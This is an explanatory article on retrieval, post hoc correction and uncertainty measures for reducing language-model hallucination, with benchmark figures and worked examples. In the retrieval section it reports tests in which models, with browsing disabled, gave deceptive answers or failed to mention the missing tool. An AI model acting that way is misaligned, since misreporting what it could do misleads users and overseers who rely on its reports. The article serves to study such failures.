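# Retrieval, post hoc correction and uncertainty signals as remedies for language-model hallucination, and the criticism that they treat errors downstream

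## What these remedies are meant to fix

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which sometimes make false or unsupported statements without warning, in the same confident prose as true ones. Researchers call this hallucination. Developers rely on three main kinds of remedy. Retrieval finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model before it answers. Post hoc correction checks a finished draft and edits or deletes what fails the check. Uncertainty signals measure or express how likely an answer is to be wrong, and can lead the system to withhold it. Critics object that all three deal with errors downstream and leave the model itself unchanged. Whether they are right depends partly on where the errors come from, and therefore on how a model writes an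 answer.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text it has so far (its context), it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. The system picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the context and repeats the process. *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a set of textbook slides from Stanford, gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Question answering works the same way. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a decent model assigns a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin"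 once "Charles" is in the context.

The model produces "Darwin" without looking anything up, because the training text made that word likely in that position. In pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, statements are not labeled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains. The model learns only from examples of fluent language. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows consistent patterns, but a model can gives a well-formed date for a stranger's birthday even though no pattern determines it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

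A model's fluency reflects how well it has learned the patterns of language, and a false sentence can fit those patterns as well as a true one. Fluency also makes errors harder to notice. Alansari and Luqman (2025) note in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that older, cruder language models often wrote nonsense, which made their errors easy to spot.

Word-by-word writing is not in itself to blame, though. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a Claude model that internally represented a rhyme word before it began the line ending in that word. Kalai and colleagues note that people also utter one word at a time, and their argument applies to any model fit to the distribution of text, whatever its architecture.

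### One question, followed through the system

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The correct answer, which is easy to check, is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, 2001). ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it 2002. DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005. Llama gave one about learning and playing games and placed it at MIT in 2007. None of them searched the web. These models are now old, but the example is still useful because each wrong title is plausible for a machine learning dissertation.

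Retrieval happens before the model writes the first word of its answer. The system turns the question into a search, finds a source such as the university's list of theses, and pastes the relevant entry into the context. The model then runs the same loop as before, but it now computes its probabilities from text that includes the true title, so "Probabilistic" is far more likely to come first.

A confidence measure acts while the model writes, or just after. The system can read the token probabilities. If they are spread thinly at the first word of the title, many titles were possible. A standard summary of the spread is entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, calculate an entropy of about 0.90 for three possible next words with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Entropy falls as one word becomes much more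 likely than the others. The system can also put the question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. OpenAI reports that one widely used chatbot produced three different titles for Kalai's dissertation. The system can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

Whichever uncertainty measure it uses, the system may then pass the answer on, attach a caution, send the question off for retrieval, or abstain (decline to answer). The result depends on how well the measure separates right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) and whether it matches the share that are right (calibration). Pesaranghader and Li point out that entropy stays low when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. A chatbot that always named the "Boosting" title would therefore pass an entropy check.

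Post hoc correction comes last, once a draft exists. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes the general form. A critic model takes the question and the draft and returns feedback, which may be as little as "good" or "bad". A refining model then uses that feedback to rewrite the draft. In the dissertation case, a critic with access to a library catalogue would report that neither the title nor the year matches the record, and the refining model would replace both. A critic without a catalogue can rely only on its own weights, which may have the same gap as those of the model that wrote the draft.

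### Two standards, and the matter of confidence

A language model's answer can contradict facts about the world, or it can depart from the text or instructions the user supplied. Alansari and Luqman call the first a factuality error, such as naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, and the second a faithfulness error. In their example of a faithfulness error, a model reads a passage saying that plastic pollution harms marine life and concludes that it disrupts recycling in cities. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction.

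An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. If the search for Kalai's dissertation turns up a page that wrongly dates it 2002, the answer "2002" is faithful but wrong, and the correct answer, "2001", is unfaithful. Checking factuality requires some outside authority on the world, whereas checking faithfulness, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes in its review of definitions, requires only a comparison with the evidence the model was meant to use. Once retrieval has put a good document in the context, the remaining problem is largely one of faithfulness.

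Sometimes a question contains all the evidence needed to answer it, so a search would add none. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1.

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the factuality and faithfulness labels confuse the source of an error with the standard for judging it. That seems right, and the labels should be used only for the standard. If a chatbot gives a false title even though the correct catalogue entry is in its context, its answer fails on both factuality and faithfulness, and neither label explains the error.

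Some definitions of hallucination also depend on how confidently an error is stated. If ChatGPT had written that the title may have been "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics" but that it was unsure, the title would still be wrong. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that this should not count as a hallucination, because the reader has a cue to check. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, likewise use the word only for errors stated without appropriate qualification.

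Much of the field counts errors as hallucinations even when the model expresses doubt. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a test of 4,326 short factual questions, including one that asks which Dutch player scored in a 2022 World Cup match. An answer is graded incorrect if it names the right player but adds that a teammate also scored, even if the addition is marked "not totally sure". Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. A published "hallucination rate" is therefore often a plain error rate, and a model that learns to express doubt about its mistakes won't score better on a test graded like SimpleQA.

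### Counting answers

For a set of short questions with one right answer each, let *N* be the number of questions, *C* the correct answers, *W* the wrong ones and *A* the abstentions. The formulas below follow *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026). The counts are invented, and none of the wrong answers is hedged, so each one is a hallucination.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy, *C*/*N* | Accuracy on attempted questions, *C*/(*C*+*W*) | Hallucination rate, *W*/*N* | Abstention rate, *A*/*N* |
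|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Abstains when unsure | 35 | 15 | 50 | 35% | 70% | 15% | 50% |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | undefined | 0% | 100% |

The model in the bottom row has a hallucination rate of zero but is useless, so a low rate means little unless you know how many questions the model attempted. The model in the middle row gave up five correct answers to avoid 45 wrong ones, which seems worthwhile for legal research but perhaps not for a trivia quiz.

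Real models differ in much the same way. On SimpleQA, by OpenAI's figures, o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although only about 24% of its attempted answers were right, against 46% for its successor. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found two small open models whose answers matched the reference descriptions equally often, 38.8% of the time, but the one that abstained more hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and the other on 58.7%.

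Scoring by accuracy gives zero for both an abstention and an error, so guessing can only help a model's score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that this grading is part of the reason models still hallucinate even when they have retrieval and self-verification.

Studies also use different denominators for the hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get fully right, including abstentions. By this measure, the top row of the table would have a hallucination rate of 100%, and the middle row 23%. The paper reports an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The two figures add up to more than 100% because the 81% applies only to the other 61% of questions;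 as a share of all questions, it is about 49%. The paper's overall index adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so a model that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models tested.

### What "downstream" means

Retrieval happens before the model writes anything, so calling it "downstream" makes little sense if the word refers to timing. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) nevertheless classifies it as post hoc correction. Retrieval also doesn't fit well into either category that Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) define in *Hallucinations in LLMs*: mitigation, which acts on outputs after a hallucination has occurred, and prevention, which changes the training data or the training process.

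A remedy is "downstream" in the useful sense if it changes what goes into the model or handles what comes out, but leaves the model's dispositions alone. These are its tendencies, fixed in its weights by training, to read a context in a certain way and to answer, hedge or decline to answer. One can test for this by removing the remedy. Without the search engine, the critic and the confidence threshold, the model will respond to another request for Kalai's dissertation just as it did before. Prompts are also downstream because, as the Stanford slides explain, they change the context and the activity in the network but not the weights. Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

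Anthropic's researchers found a circuit in Claude that is active by default and makes the model say it lacks the information to answer. When a question concerns someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature that represents known entities suppresses the circuit and Claude answers. Claude declines to answer when asked about an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known" feature artificially, Claude claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same error happens without intervention when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. If other models work similarly, they are likely to invent a thesis title for a researcher whose name appears on many papers but whose thesis title is rarely mentioned.

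The criticism that these remedies treat errors downstream applies to some uncertainty techniques but not others. A threshold on token probabilities is downstream. But further training that makes a model abstain on unfamiliar names, or match its wording to its confidence, changes the model's weights and therefore how it is disposed to answer. Yona and colleagues list training against overconfidence among training-time methods, separately from methods that steer a model without changing its weights.

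### Where the positions part

A language model can hallucinate because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it misapplies knowledge it has. Kim and colleagues call the first kind of error a confabulation and the second a semantic illusion, and 19 of the 24 authors they surveyed ranked this distinction as the most important dimension of hallucination. If the title of Kalai's dissertation is nowhere in the model's weights, retrieval is the natural remedy. If the title is there but the model fails to produce it, a retrieved document may still help, but missing knowledge is not the cause of the error. A single wrong answer doesn't show which kind of error occurred. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a paper on conflicts between a model's memory and its documents, notes that another prompt or another sample can bring out knowledge that the first attempt missed.

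Retrieval helps only to the extent that the model reads the retrieved documents properly and weighs them sensibly against what it has already learned. *Don't Pick a Winner* reports that a Qwen model failed on 37.9% of test records both from memory alone and from the documents alone, and a Llama model on 45.8%. Bad documents or poor reading by the models could produce such figures.

A model has to notice its own errors before it can correct them without outside evidence or warn users about them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four fairly small open models and found that they failed mainly at monitoring. They rarely caught their own mistakes while reasoning, but an expression of doubt inserted from outside steered them off a wrong path. Even with the error pointed out, they repaired it less than 40% of the time.

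Self-regulation means that a model monitors its own state and changes what it does in response, by hedging, searching, correcting itself or stopping. Yona and colleagues think developers can instil part of this in principle, because a model needs access only to its own state, not to the truth, to report its uncertainty. However, *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* suggests that, for now, an external monitor should detect errors and the model should only respond to them.

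## Retrieval: supplying the missing facts

The argument for retrieval is that most false answers come from gaps in a model's parametric knowledge (what it can state from its weights alone), so developers should supply the missing facts. On this view, a chatbot invents a title for Kalai's dissertation because its weights either don't encode the real one or encode it too weakly, and careful reasoning won't recover it.

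The diagnosis fits how language models are trained. Their weights hold nothing about events after training ends, and they hold rare facts poorly, such as birthdays that appear only once in the training text. A collection of documents avoids both problems because its owner can add a page at any time, and a search can find a fact that appears on only one page.

The most direct evidence, and some of the oldest, comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which gave retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) its name. Its system answered questions using an index of Wikipedia. The researchers made one index from a December 2016 copy and another from a December 2018 copy, then asked about 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018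 leaders with the 2018 index. Accuracy fell to 12% for 2016 leaders with the 2018 index, and to 4% for 2018 leaders with the 2016 index. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the documents must account for the difference.

If retrieval works by filling gaps in a model's knowledge, it should help most with obscure facts. Results in *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) fit this prediction. On 1,399 questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages drew fewer than 100 views a month, retrieval raised the accuracy of Llama2-chat, an open model from Meta, from 20.0% to 51.8%. On TriviaQA, a general trivia test, the model scored 59.3% without retrieval, and retrieval added half a percentage point.

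### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the developer splits the documents into short passages, because a whole book would make the relevant sentence hard to find and take up too much of the context. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder, a neural network trained for the purpose, then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the passage is about. The system stores the embeddings in an index.

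When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into an embedding. The system takes the inner product of this embedding with each stored one, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Training raises the inner products between questions and the passages that answer them, so a question about a "doctoral dissertation" can match a catalogue entry for a "Ph.D. thesis". The system keeps the *k* passages with the highest inner products. Lewis and colleagues set *k* to 5 or 10 in training.

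BM25, an older search method that scores passages by the words they share with the question, is still competitive on some tasks. In the same experiments, the system did slightly better with BM25 than with the trained retriever at checking claims full of names. But on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, it scored 31.8% with BM25 and 44.0% with the trained retriever.

The scores also serve as weights. Softmax turns them into probabilities, and the 2020 system combined the passages with this formula:

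*p*(*y*|*x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*z*|*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*, *z*)

Here *x* is the question, *y* is a possible answer and *z* is a passage, and the sum runs over the *k* retrieved passages. The retriever gives each passage the weight *p*(*z*|*x*), and *p*(*y*|*x*, *z*) is the probability that the model writes *y* with *z* in its context.

Suppose the retriever finds two passages for the question about Kalai's dissertation. It gives the university's catalogue entry a weight of 0.7 and a page about Kalai's later research a weight of 0.3. (A gap of about 0.85 between their inner products would produce this split.) The model gives the right title with probability 0.9 when it reads the catalogue entry and 0.2 when it reads the other page. The probability of a right answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Reversing the weights alone would lower it to 0.41.

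Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and the writing model together to make correct answers more probable. They kept the passage encoder fixed because changing it would have required rebuilding the index. The RAG system scored 44.5% on Natural Questions with a writing model of only 400 million parameters. T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters and answered from its weights alone, scored 34.5%.

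One example in the 2020 paper fits the diagnosis of missing facts less well. The researchers asked for a quiz clue about Hemingway from a variant that could draw on a different passage for each token. One passage had the most influence as the model began the title *A Farewell to Arms*, and another as it began *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, no passage had much influence. The model could complete the titles from what was stored in its parameters, and the researchers confirmed this by giving "The Sun" to a version without retrieval, which completed the title. A retrieved passage can therefore cue a fact the model already stores, so a gain from retrieval does not prove that the fact was missing.

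### How current systems differ

Most current systems leave out the weighted sum. They put the question and all the passages into the context together, and the model writes a single answer from them. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) traces this to Fusion-in-Decoder, a 2021 design that let the model attend to several documents at once. Live web search results can go into the context the same way.

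This lets a model combine a name from one page with a date from another, but it also removes the explicit weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which a developer could inspect in the 2020 formula. The retriever still decides which passages enter the context and in what order, while the model's own dispositions now determine how much each passage counts. Critics of downstream remedies think the problem lies in those dispositions.

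The last step is citation. The developer numbers the passages and instructs the model to mark each claim with the number of its source, so that a reader can check whether the source exists and supports the claim. How well this works depends on the model. In tests by Asai and colleagues, ChatGPT with retrieved passages scored 65.1 out of 100 for citation precision, which measures whether the cited passage fully supports the claim. Alpaca, a small open model, scored 5.5 with retrieval. Without retrieval, a model must cite from memory. Asai, quoted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, reported that GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong when it had no internet access.

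### Refinements

Developers can improve the retrieved passages, check them, or search only when a search is likely to help. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems*, sort such techniques by whether they act on the query, the choice of passages, the prompt, or the finished answer. None of the steps in their pipeline requires further training of the model, so they all treat errors downstream.

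Reranking improves the choice of passages. The first search has to be fast, so it compares the question's embedding with passage embeddings computed in advance. A reranker processes the question and a passage together, which is more accurate but slower, so developers apply it only to the top candidates. For the Kalai question, a page about boosting algorithms might have an embedding close to the question's but not contain the title. Zhao and colleagues describe rerankers that order passages by how well they would support an answer, not just by similarity.

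In corrective retrieval, an evaluator grades the retrieved passages before the model answers. If they look good, the system keeps the relevant parts. If they look poor, it discards them and searches elsewhere, usually on the open web. In doubtful cases, it can keep the relevant parts and also run a new search. The method depends on the evaluator, which may rate a plausible but unhelpful page as useful.

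Retrieval on demand addresses a different problem, which is that unnecessary passages can make answers worse. When Asai and colleagues gave ChatGPT retrieved passages, its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 65.7% on TriviaQA and from 70.1% to 54.7% on a test of public health claims.

Their own system, Self-RAG, is a model trained to decide when to retrieve passages and to judge the ones it receives. They added "reflection tokens" to its vocabulary, which the model predicts in the same way as words. Before each sentence, it predicts whether retrieval would help. If so, a retriever fetches several passages. For each passage separately, the model labels it relevant or irrelevant and writes a candidate sentence. It then labels the sentence fully supported, partially supported or unsupported by the passage, and rates its usefulness from 1 to 5.

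The system ranks the candidates by adding the probability of the sentence to a weighted sum of the probabilities of the best labels. By default, relevance and support have a weight of 1 and usefulness has a weight of 0.5. Suppose there are two candidates for Kalai's title, with invented probabilities. The candidate from the catalogue has a sentence probability of 0.3, with 0.9 for relevance, 0.8 for support and 0.8 for usefulness, so it scores 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.4. The candidate from the page on boosting has a sentence probability of 0.5, with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.8 for the labels, so it scores 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.8. The system ranks the catalogue title first even though the other sentence has a higher probability. A developer who cares most about citations can raise the weight on support without retraining the model, but the output will be somewhat less fluent.

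To teach the model these labels, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 produce 4,000 to 20,000 examples of each type. They trained a critic model on those examples, used it to annotate a corpus of 150,000 instructions and answers, and trained the final model on the result. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 54.9% on the questions about obscure subjects. The same base model, trained on the same answers without reflection tokens and then given passages, scored 48.7%. The difference in citation precision was much larger, at 66.9 against 5.0.

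Self-RAG is therefore only partly a downstream remedy. Its search engine is external to the model, but its training changes how the model tends to respond. The model would still predict whether it needed evidence without the search engine.

Agents take retrieval on demand further by searching repeatedly. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a model that researches a question in many steps and changes course in response to what it reads. To find the title of Kalai's dissertation, an agent might first find a CV that gives only the university and year, then search that university's list of theses. In *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, Willison (2025) wrote that the old advice not to use chatbots as search engines no longer held, because GPT-5 Thinking would do an "often unreasonable amount of work" to find an answer.

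### What search has achieved

The largest gains are on short factual questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3, an earlier reasoning model, answered 54% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and 46% wrongly without web access. With browsing, it answered 95.4% correctly and 4.6% wrongly, a tenth as many errors, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). GPT-5-thinking answered 55% correctly without search and 95.1% with it, according to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). The older and weaker GPT-4o scored 44% without search, and its search version scored 90%.

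These scores are close to the maximum of around 97%, since about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are flawed. Models that had failed on about half of the test answered nearly all of it correctly once they could look things up. This is strong evidence that they had failed because they lacked the facts, at least on this kind of question.

But SimpleQA strongly favours retrieval. Each question has one short, undisputed answer, so a model has little left to do once a search finds the right page. Fan and colleagues point out that this makes such tests easy to solve with retrieval. On their own harder test, about 30% of claims were unsupported even in the best configuration with search.

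OpenAI also measured longer answers, in which a model chooses what to assert. For LongFact, models wrote detailed responses about concepts or particular things, such as people and places. For FActScore, they wrote biographies. OpenAI had o3 split each response into claims and check them on the web. The table gives the share of claims that were wrong, from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Every factual error counts, even if the model expressed doubt.

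| Test | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing | GPT-5-thinking, no browsing | GPT-5-thinking, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact, objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore, biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Browsing helped in every row, and most of all on biographies, which are full of details that models store poorly in their weights. The difference between models is harder to explain by missing facts. GPT-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing on all three tests. Yet the two models had almost the same accuracy on SimpleQA without the web, 55% and 54%, so GPT-5-thinking doesn't seem to have known many more facts. A likely explanation is that its training made it more careful about which claims to include, although the charts don't show whether this was the cause.

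OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports a similar gap on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Even with browsing available to both models, 4.8% of GPT-5-thinking's responses contained a major factual error, compared with 22.0% of o3's. The automated grader agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

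Error rates with browsing have continued to fall in some areas. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports error rates below 1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in each of five domains, including law, tax and current events. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't repeat the comparison with and without browsing. It tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged an error, and Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than its predecessor.

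The benefit also depends on the model. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), models used web results to detect, locate and correct hallucinations in text. Search helped all the models, but the strongest improved only marginally. Weaker models gained more but could still trail the best models working without search, which suggests that missing facts were not their only handicap.

### Where retrieval itself falls short

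Retrieval can supply missing facts only if the search finds a document that contains them. Lewis and colleagues compared the passages their system retrieved with the Wikipedia articles that human annotators had chosen as evidence. The top passage came from one of those articles in 71% of cases, and at least one of the top ten did in 90%. Defenders of retrieval can reply that this system searched a fixed index once, whereas an agent on the open web can keep looking. They can also point out that a failed search gives the system a reason to abstain.

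A model has to act on that information, though, and models have not always done so. OpenAI tested models on tasks that required browsing after disabling the browsing tool or making it return errors. The *GPT-5 System Card* classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, and 11% of GPT-5-thinking's. OpenAI had rewarded GPT-5-thinking in training for admitting that it couldn't complete such tasks. In a later test of the same kind, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing search tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The problem is fixable, but GPT-5-thinking improved through training, not better retrieval.

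Badly formed queries are easier to fix. A user might ask about "Kalai's thesis" when several researchers share that surname, or ask three questions in one sentence. Zhao and colleagues describe systems that ask the user to clarify, split a question into parts, or step back to a broader one. In another method, a model writes a hypothetical document that would answer the question, and the system searches for real documents that resemble it. The hypothetical document may contain invented facts, but it only guides the search. *SmartSearch* (2026) trains search agents to refine their queries, with rewards for intermediate steps as well as the final result.

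Retrieving outdated documents leads to outdated answers, as the 4% score in the experiment on world leaders shows. Defenders reply that an outdated index is much easier to fix than outdated weights, since replacing it requires no retraining. Systems can also restrict a search to recent sources, in one case to the previous two weeks, or estimate how long a fact is likely to stay true. Updating the index doesn't help if the search still ranks a popular old page above a recent one, so some retrievers give timeliness more weight than popularity.

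Wrong documents are the hardest case, because a model that follows them faithfully will repeat their mistakes. Lewis and colleagues acknowledged that no source, including Wikipedia, will ever be entirely factual. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results, and its hardest set is built from questions that models such as GPT-4.1 almost never got right. Defenders of retrieval propose more searching, since an agent that reads several sources can notice that they disagree. Results from ChatGPT agent give this some support. It scored 91.4% on SimpleQA, below o3's 95.4%, but OpenAI found cases in which the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible mistakes in the answer key, including some that may have come from Wikipedia. OpenAI didn't say how much of the four-point difference those cases explain.

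Finally, retrieval costs money and time. Searches are cheap; Fan and colleagues paid about 11 cents for the search calls needed to check ten responses containing some 120 claims. But the model must also read the results, and Self-RAG writes a separate candidate sentence for every passage. OpenAI notes that many developers' queries to its models don't use browsing, which is one reason it also tried to reduce errors in answers from memory.

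Retrieving only when needed is the natural way to save money, but it can reduce accuracy. When Asai and colleagues made Self-RAG search less often, accuracy fell a little on public health claims and considerably more on questions about obscure subjects. A system can skip searches safely only if it can identify which questions its model can answer from memory.

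## Post hoc correction: checking and rewriting the answer

Post hoc correction does not require deciding in advance when to search. The model writes a draft, and a checker then looks up the claims in it. Supporters argue that errors in the draft are acceptable if a reliable checker reviews it before anyone uses it. A magazine can publish accurate articles by a careless writer if its fact-checkers are thorough, and a chatbot's users likewise need only the final version to be right.

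The best argument for this view is that checking is easier than writing. A checker can compare a proposed title for Kalai's dissertation with a catalogue entry instead of having to recall the title. Li and Flanigan (2025), in *RAC*, point out that a model can write false statements even when every document in its context is correct. A check on the finished text can catch those errors as well as the ones caused by missing facts. It also works on commercial models whose weights the developer can't change, as *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) notes.

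*KAPPA* (2026) describes a case in which post hoc checking succeeded. Its language-model agents check the proofs in statistics papers and write a report for the papers' authors. The draft report contained errors in every run, and a separate fact check found them before delivery. It found between 14 and 25 problems in each of five drafts. One draft advised the authors to add an argument for a step they had called "well known", although none of the agents' reviews had suggested this. The conditions were favourable because the fact check could compare the report with a record of what the reviews contained.

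### From draft to corrected answer

Suppose a chatbot writes that Adam Kalai finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2002 with a dissertation called "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The standard pipeline first splits this into atomic claims, short sentences that each state one fact, in this case the university, the year or the title. Without the split, a judge would have to accept or reject the whole sentence even if only part of it was right. The system then rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "the dissertation" with "Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation".

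The system then searches for evidence on each claim. A judge, usually a language model, compares the claim with the passages found and labels it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Given the catalogue entry, the judge should mark the university as supported and the year and title as contradicted. Finally, an editing model rewrites the sentence, keeping the supported claim and correcting the other two.

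Unverifiable claims are harder to handle. If the draft adds that the dissertation won a prize and no passage mentions one, the system can delete the claim, hedge it or leave it alone. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gives an algorithm that qualifies or removes such claims in finished research reports, and Zhao and colleagues describe a system that keeps only confirmed statements. Li and Flanigan leave unverifiable claims in, because removing them gave worse results in early tests. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which traces the numbers in AI-written papers to their sources, also warns against treating "not verified" as "false". With its checker, doing so would wrongly reject more claims than it correctly flagged, so a human reviewer checks the unverified numbers.

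### From RARR to RAC

RARR, a method from 2023, writes several questions about each sentence of a draft, searches the web for each question and revises the text after each search, trying to change as little as possible. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reports a comparison with EFEC, an editor trained for the task, in which both received the same evidence. On drafts that answered questions from Natural Questions, EFEC raised the score for how well the evidence supported the text by 12.9 points, and RARR raised it by 8.0. However, an editor can always raise this score by writing about something else, and EFEC preserved the original intent of only 16% of the drafts, compared with 90% for RARR.

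In CRITIC (2024), the model revises the whole draft in rounds, each time writing a search query, reading the results and producing a new version. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that test its draft, answers them separately without search, and revises the draft to match. If it answers "When did Kalai finish the dissertation?" without seeing the draft, it can't copy "2002" from it, but both answers still come from the same weights. Researchers built SAFE to score answers on LongFact. It splits an answer into claims, runs five Google searches on each and decides whether the results support the claim, but it does not edit the answer.

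Li and Flanigan's Retrieval Augmented Correction (RAC) aims to cut the delay from such repeated searches. It searches once, using the user's original question, and checks every claim against the documents it finds. It then corrects the claims and rewrites the draft once. In one example, a draft biography of the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan gives his birth date as March 12, 1976 and his debut as 2003. RAC changes these to March 20, 1977 and 2002 and leaves his nationality unchanged.

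Li and Flanigan compared several correctors on biographies written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. The table gives the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported, and the time and tokens each method used as multiples of those used when writing with retrieval but no correction.

| Corrector | Draft written without documents | Draft written with documents | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
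| None | 78.9% | 93.4% | 1 | 1 |
| RARR | 79.6% | 85.5% | 70 | 21 |
| CRITIC | 85.2% | 92.0% | 8.1 | 21 |
| EVER | 93.3% | 93.7% | 98 | 13 |
| RAC | 88.2% | 93.7% | 3.9 | 3 |

EVER, which searches and corrects sentence by sentence, did best on drafts written without documents but took about 25 times as long as RAC. RAC's largest gains came on weak drafts. It raised Llama2-7B-Chat's score from 48.7% to 79.8% on drafts written without documents, but only from 90.2% to 91.5% on drafts written with them. On this test, retrieving documents before drafting usually achieved most of what correction could. GPT-4o was an exception, scoring 92.7% with retrieval alone and 94.7% when RAC corrected a draft written without documents.

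In RAC, correcting every claim worked best for drafts written from memory, but it introduced new errors into drafts written with documents, which were already good. For those drafts, Li and Flanigan added a step that verifies the claims first, so that RAC corrects only those that the documents contradict.

### Correction without outside evidence

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without new evidence or an outside check. The model writes a draft, critiques it when prompted, and revises it in response. This repeats until the model finds nothing wrong or the system reaches a limit. Self-Refine is a well-known version. The process can catch a contradiction between two paragraphs, because both are in the draft, but it can't supply a title the model never learned. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that intrinsic self-correction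 "breaks more than it fixes".

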